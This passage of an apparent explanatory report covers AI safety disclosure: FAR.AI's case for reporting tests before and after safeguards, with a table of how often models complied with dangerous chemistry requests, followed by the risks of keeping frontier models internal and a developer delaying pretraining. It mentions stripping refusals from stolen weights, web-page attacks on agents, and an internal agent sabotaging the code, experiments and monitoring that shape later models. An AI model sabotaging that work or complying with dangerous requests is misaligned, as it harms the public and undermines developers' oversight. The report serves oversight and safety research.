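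A developer may run tests without publishing them, so these counts measure disclosure rather than testing. Many of the agents run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, whose system cards report some safety results, but those results can't replace a test of the agent itself. The index covers products on the market in 2025, before most of the rules described above, and practice may have improved since.

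The test results that developers publish may be incomplete. *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that developers should report tests of dangerous abilities both before and after they add safeguards. The earlier tests show how dangerous the model could be if somebody bypasses the safeguards or steals the weights, while the later ones show whether the safeguards work, including under attack. Of seven models and systems from 2024 and early 2025, FAR.AI credited only OpenAI's o1 with detailed results of both kinds.

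FAR.AI illustrated the argument by testing GPT-4o and three models from that review. It had no access to versions without safeguards, so it measured the models' knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. It then rewrote the questions as dangerous requests and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
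|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

GPT-4o and o1 knew about equally much, but GPT-4o was far more willing to share it. Sonnet and o1 both refused most requests, but someone who stole the models and removed the refusals would gain more from o1 because it knew more. Both columns are needed to see both differences. The numbers don't mean much, since answering multiple-choice questions is very different from guiding someone through making a weapon, and FAR.AI acknowledges that its thresholds for classifying the models were arbitrary.

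The proposal is about misuse, but the same reasoning applies to an agent's own behaviour. Anthropic's two figures for web-page attacks on Mythos 5, with and without safeguards, show how much the safeguards affected the result. Publishing detailed results could help attackers, so FAR.AI asks developers to disclose at least whether a model crosses set danger thresholds. It also wants government institutes to test versions without safeguards under strict security. The Hugging Face incident adds a practical difficulty, because a test without safeguards can itself do harm if containment fails.

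### Keeping the strongest models inside

In *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026), Axios reported that many employees at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Staff were debating whether to restrict future frontier models to internal use. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

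A model kept inside the company poses less risk of public misuse than a released one, because millions of strangers can't search for a prompt that gets past its refusals. The developer can also watch the limited number of users closely and, if something goes wrong, withdraw access without breaking customers' products.

The risk of a model committing sabotage may be greater when it is used internally than when customers use it. An agent inside an AI developer can work on the code, experiments and monitoring that shape later models, while a customer's agent might have access to only one company's files. Transformer reports that Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's internal code by June 2026. Employees may also have versions without the safeguards that customers get, which makes insider misuse easier. Keeping a model internal doesn't protect outsiders either, as Hugging Face found.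 Anthropic told Axios that internal use doesn't make a model safe.

Releasing a model triggers the system card, California's public report and the EU's model report, so a company that never releases its strongest model avoids much of this scrutiny. Transluce, one of OpenAI's new assessors, can't publish its results on internal-only models. California's summaries of internal risk go to the state rather than the public, and Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models only if they appear significantly riskier than earlier ones. Keeping a model internal would therefore require stronger outside checks than releasing it. It would also require tight limits on what the model can do inside the company, since a model that writes most of the code and runs most of the experiments already has many opportunities for sabotage.

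A developer can also delay creating its next model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold it back. Anthropic, which he leads, has postponed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January 2027 so that it can first protect its model weights better and raise its alignment standards. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that the company may wait longer if it isn't satisfied by then. According to Amodei, no incident prompted the delay and no law required it.
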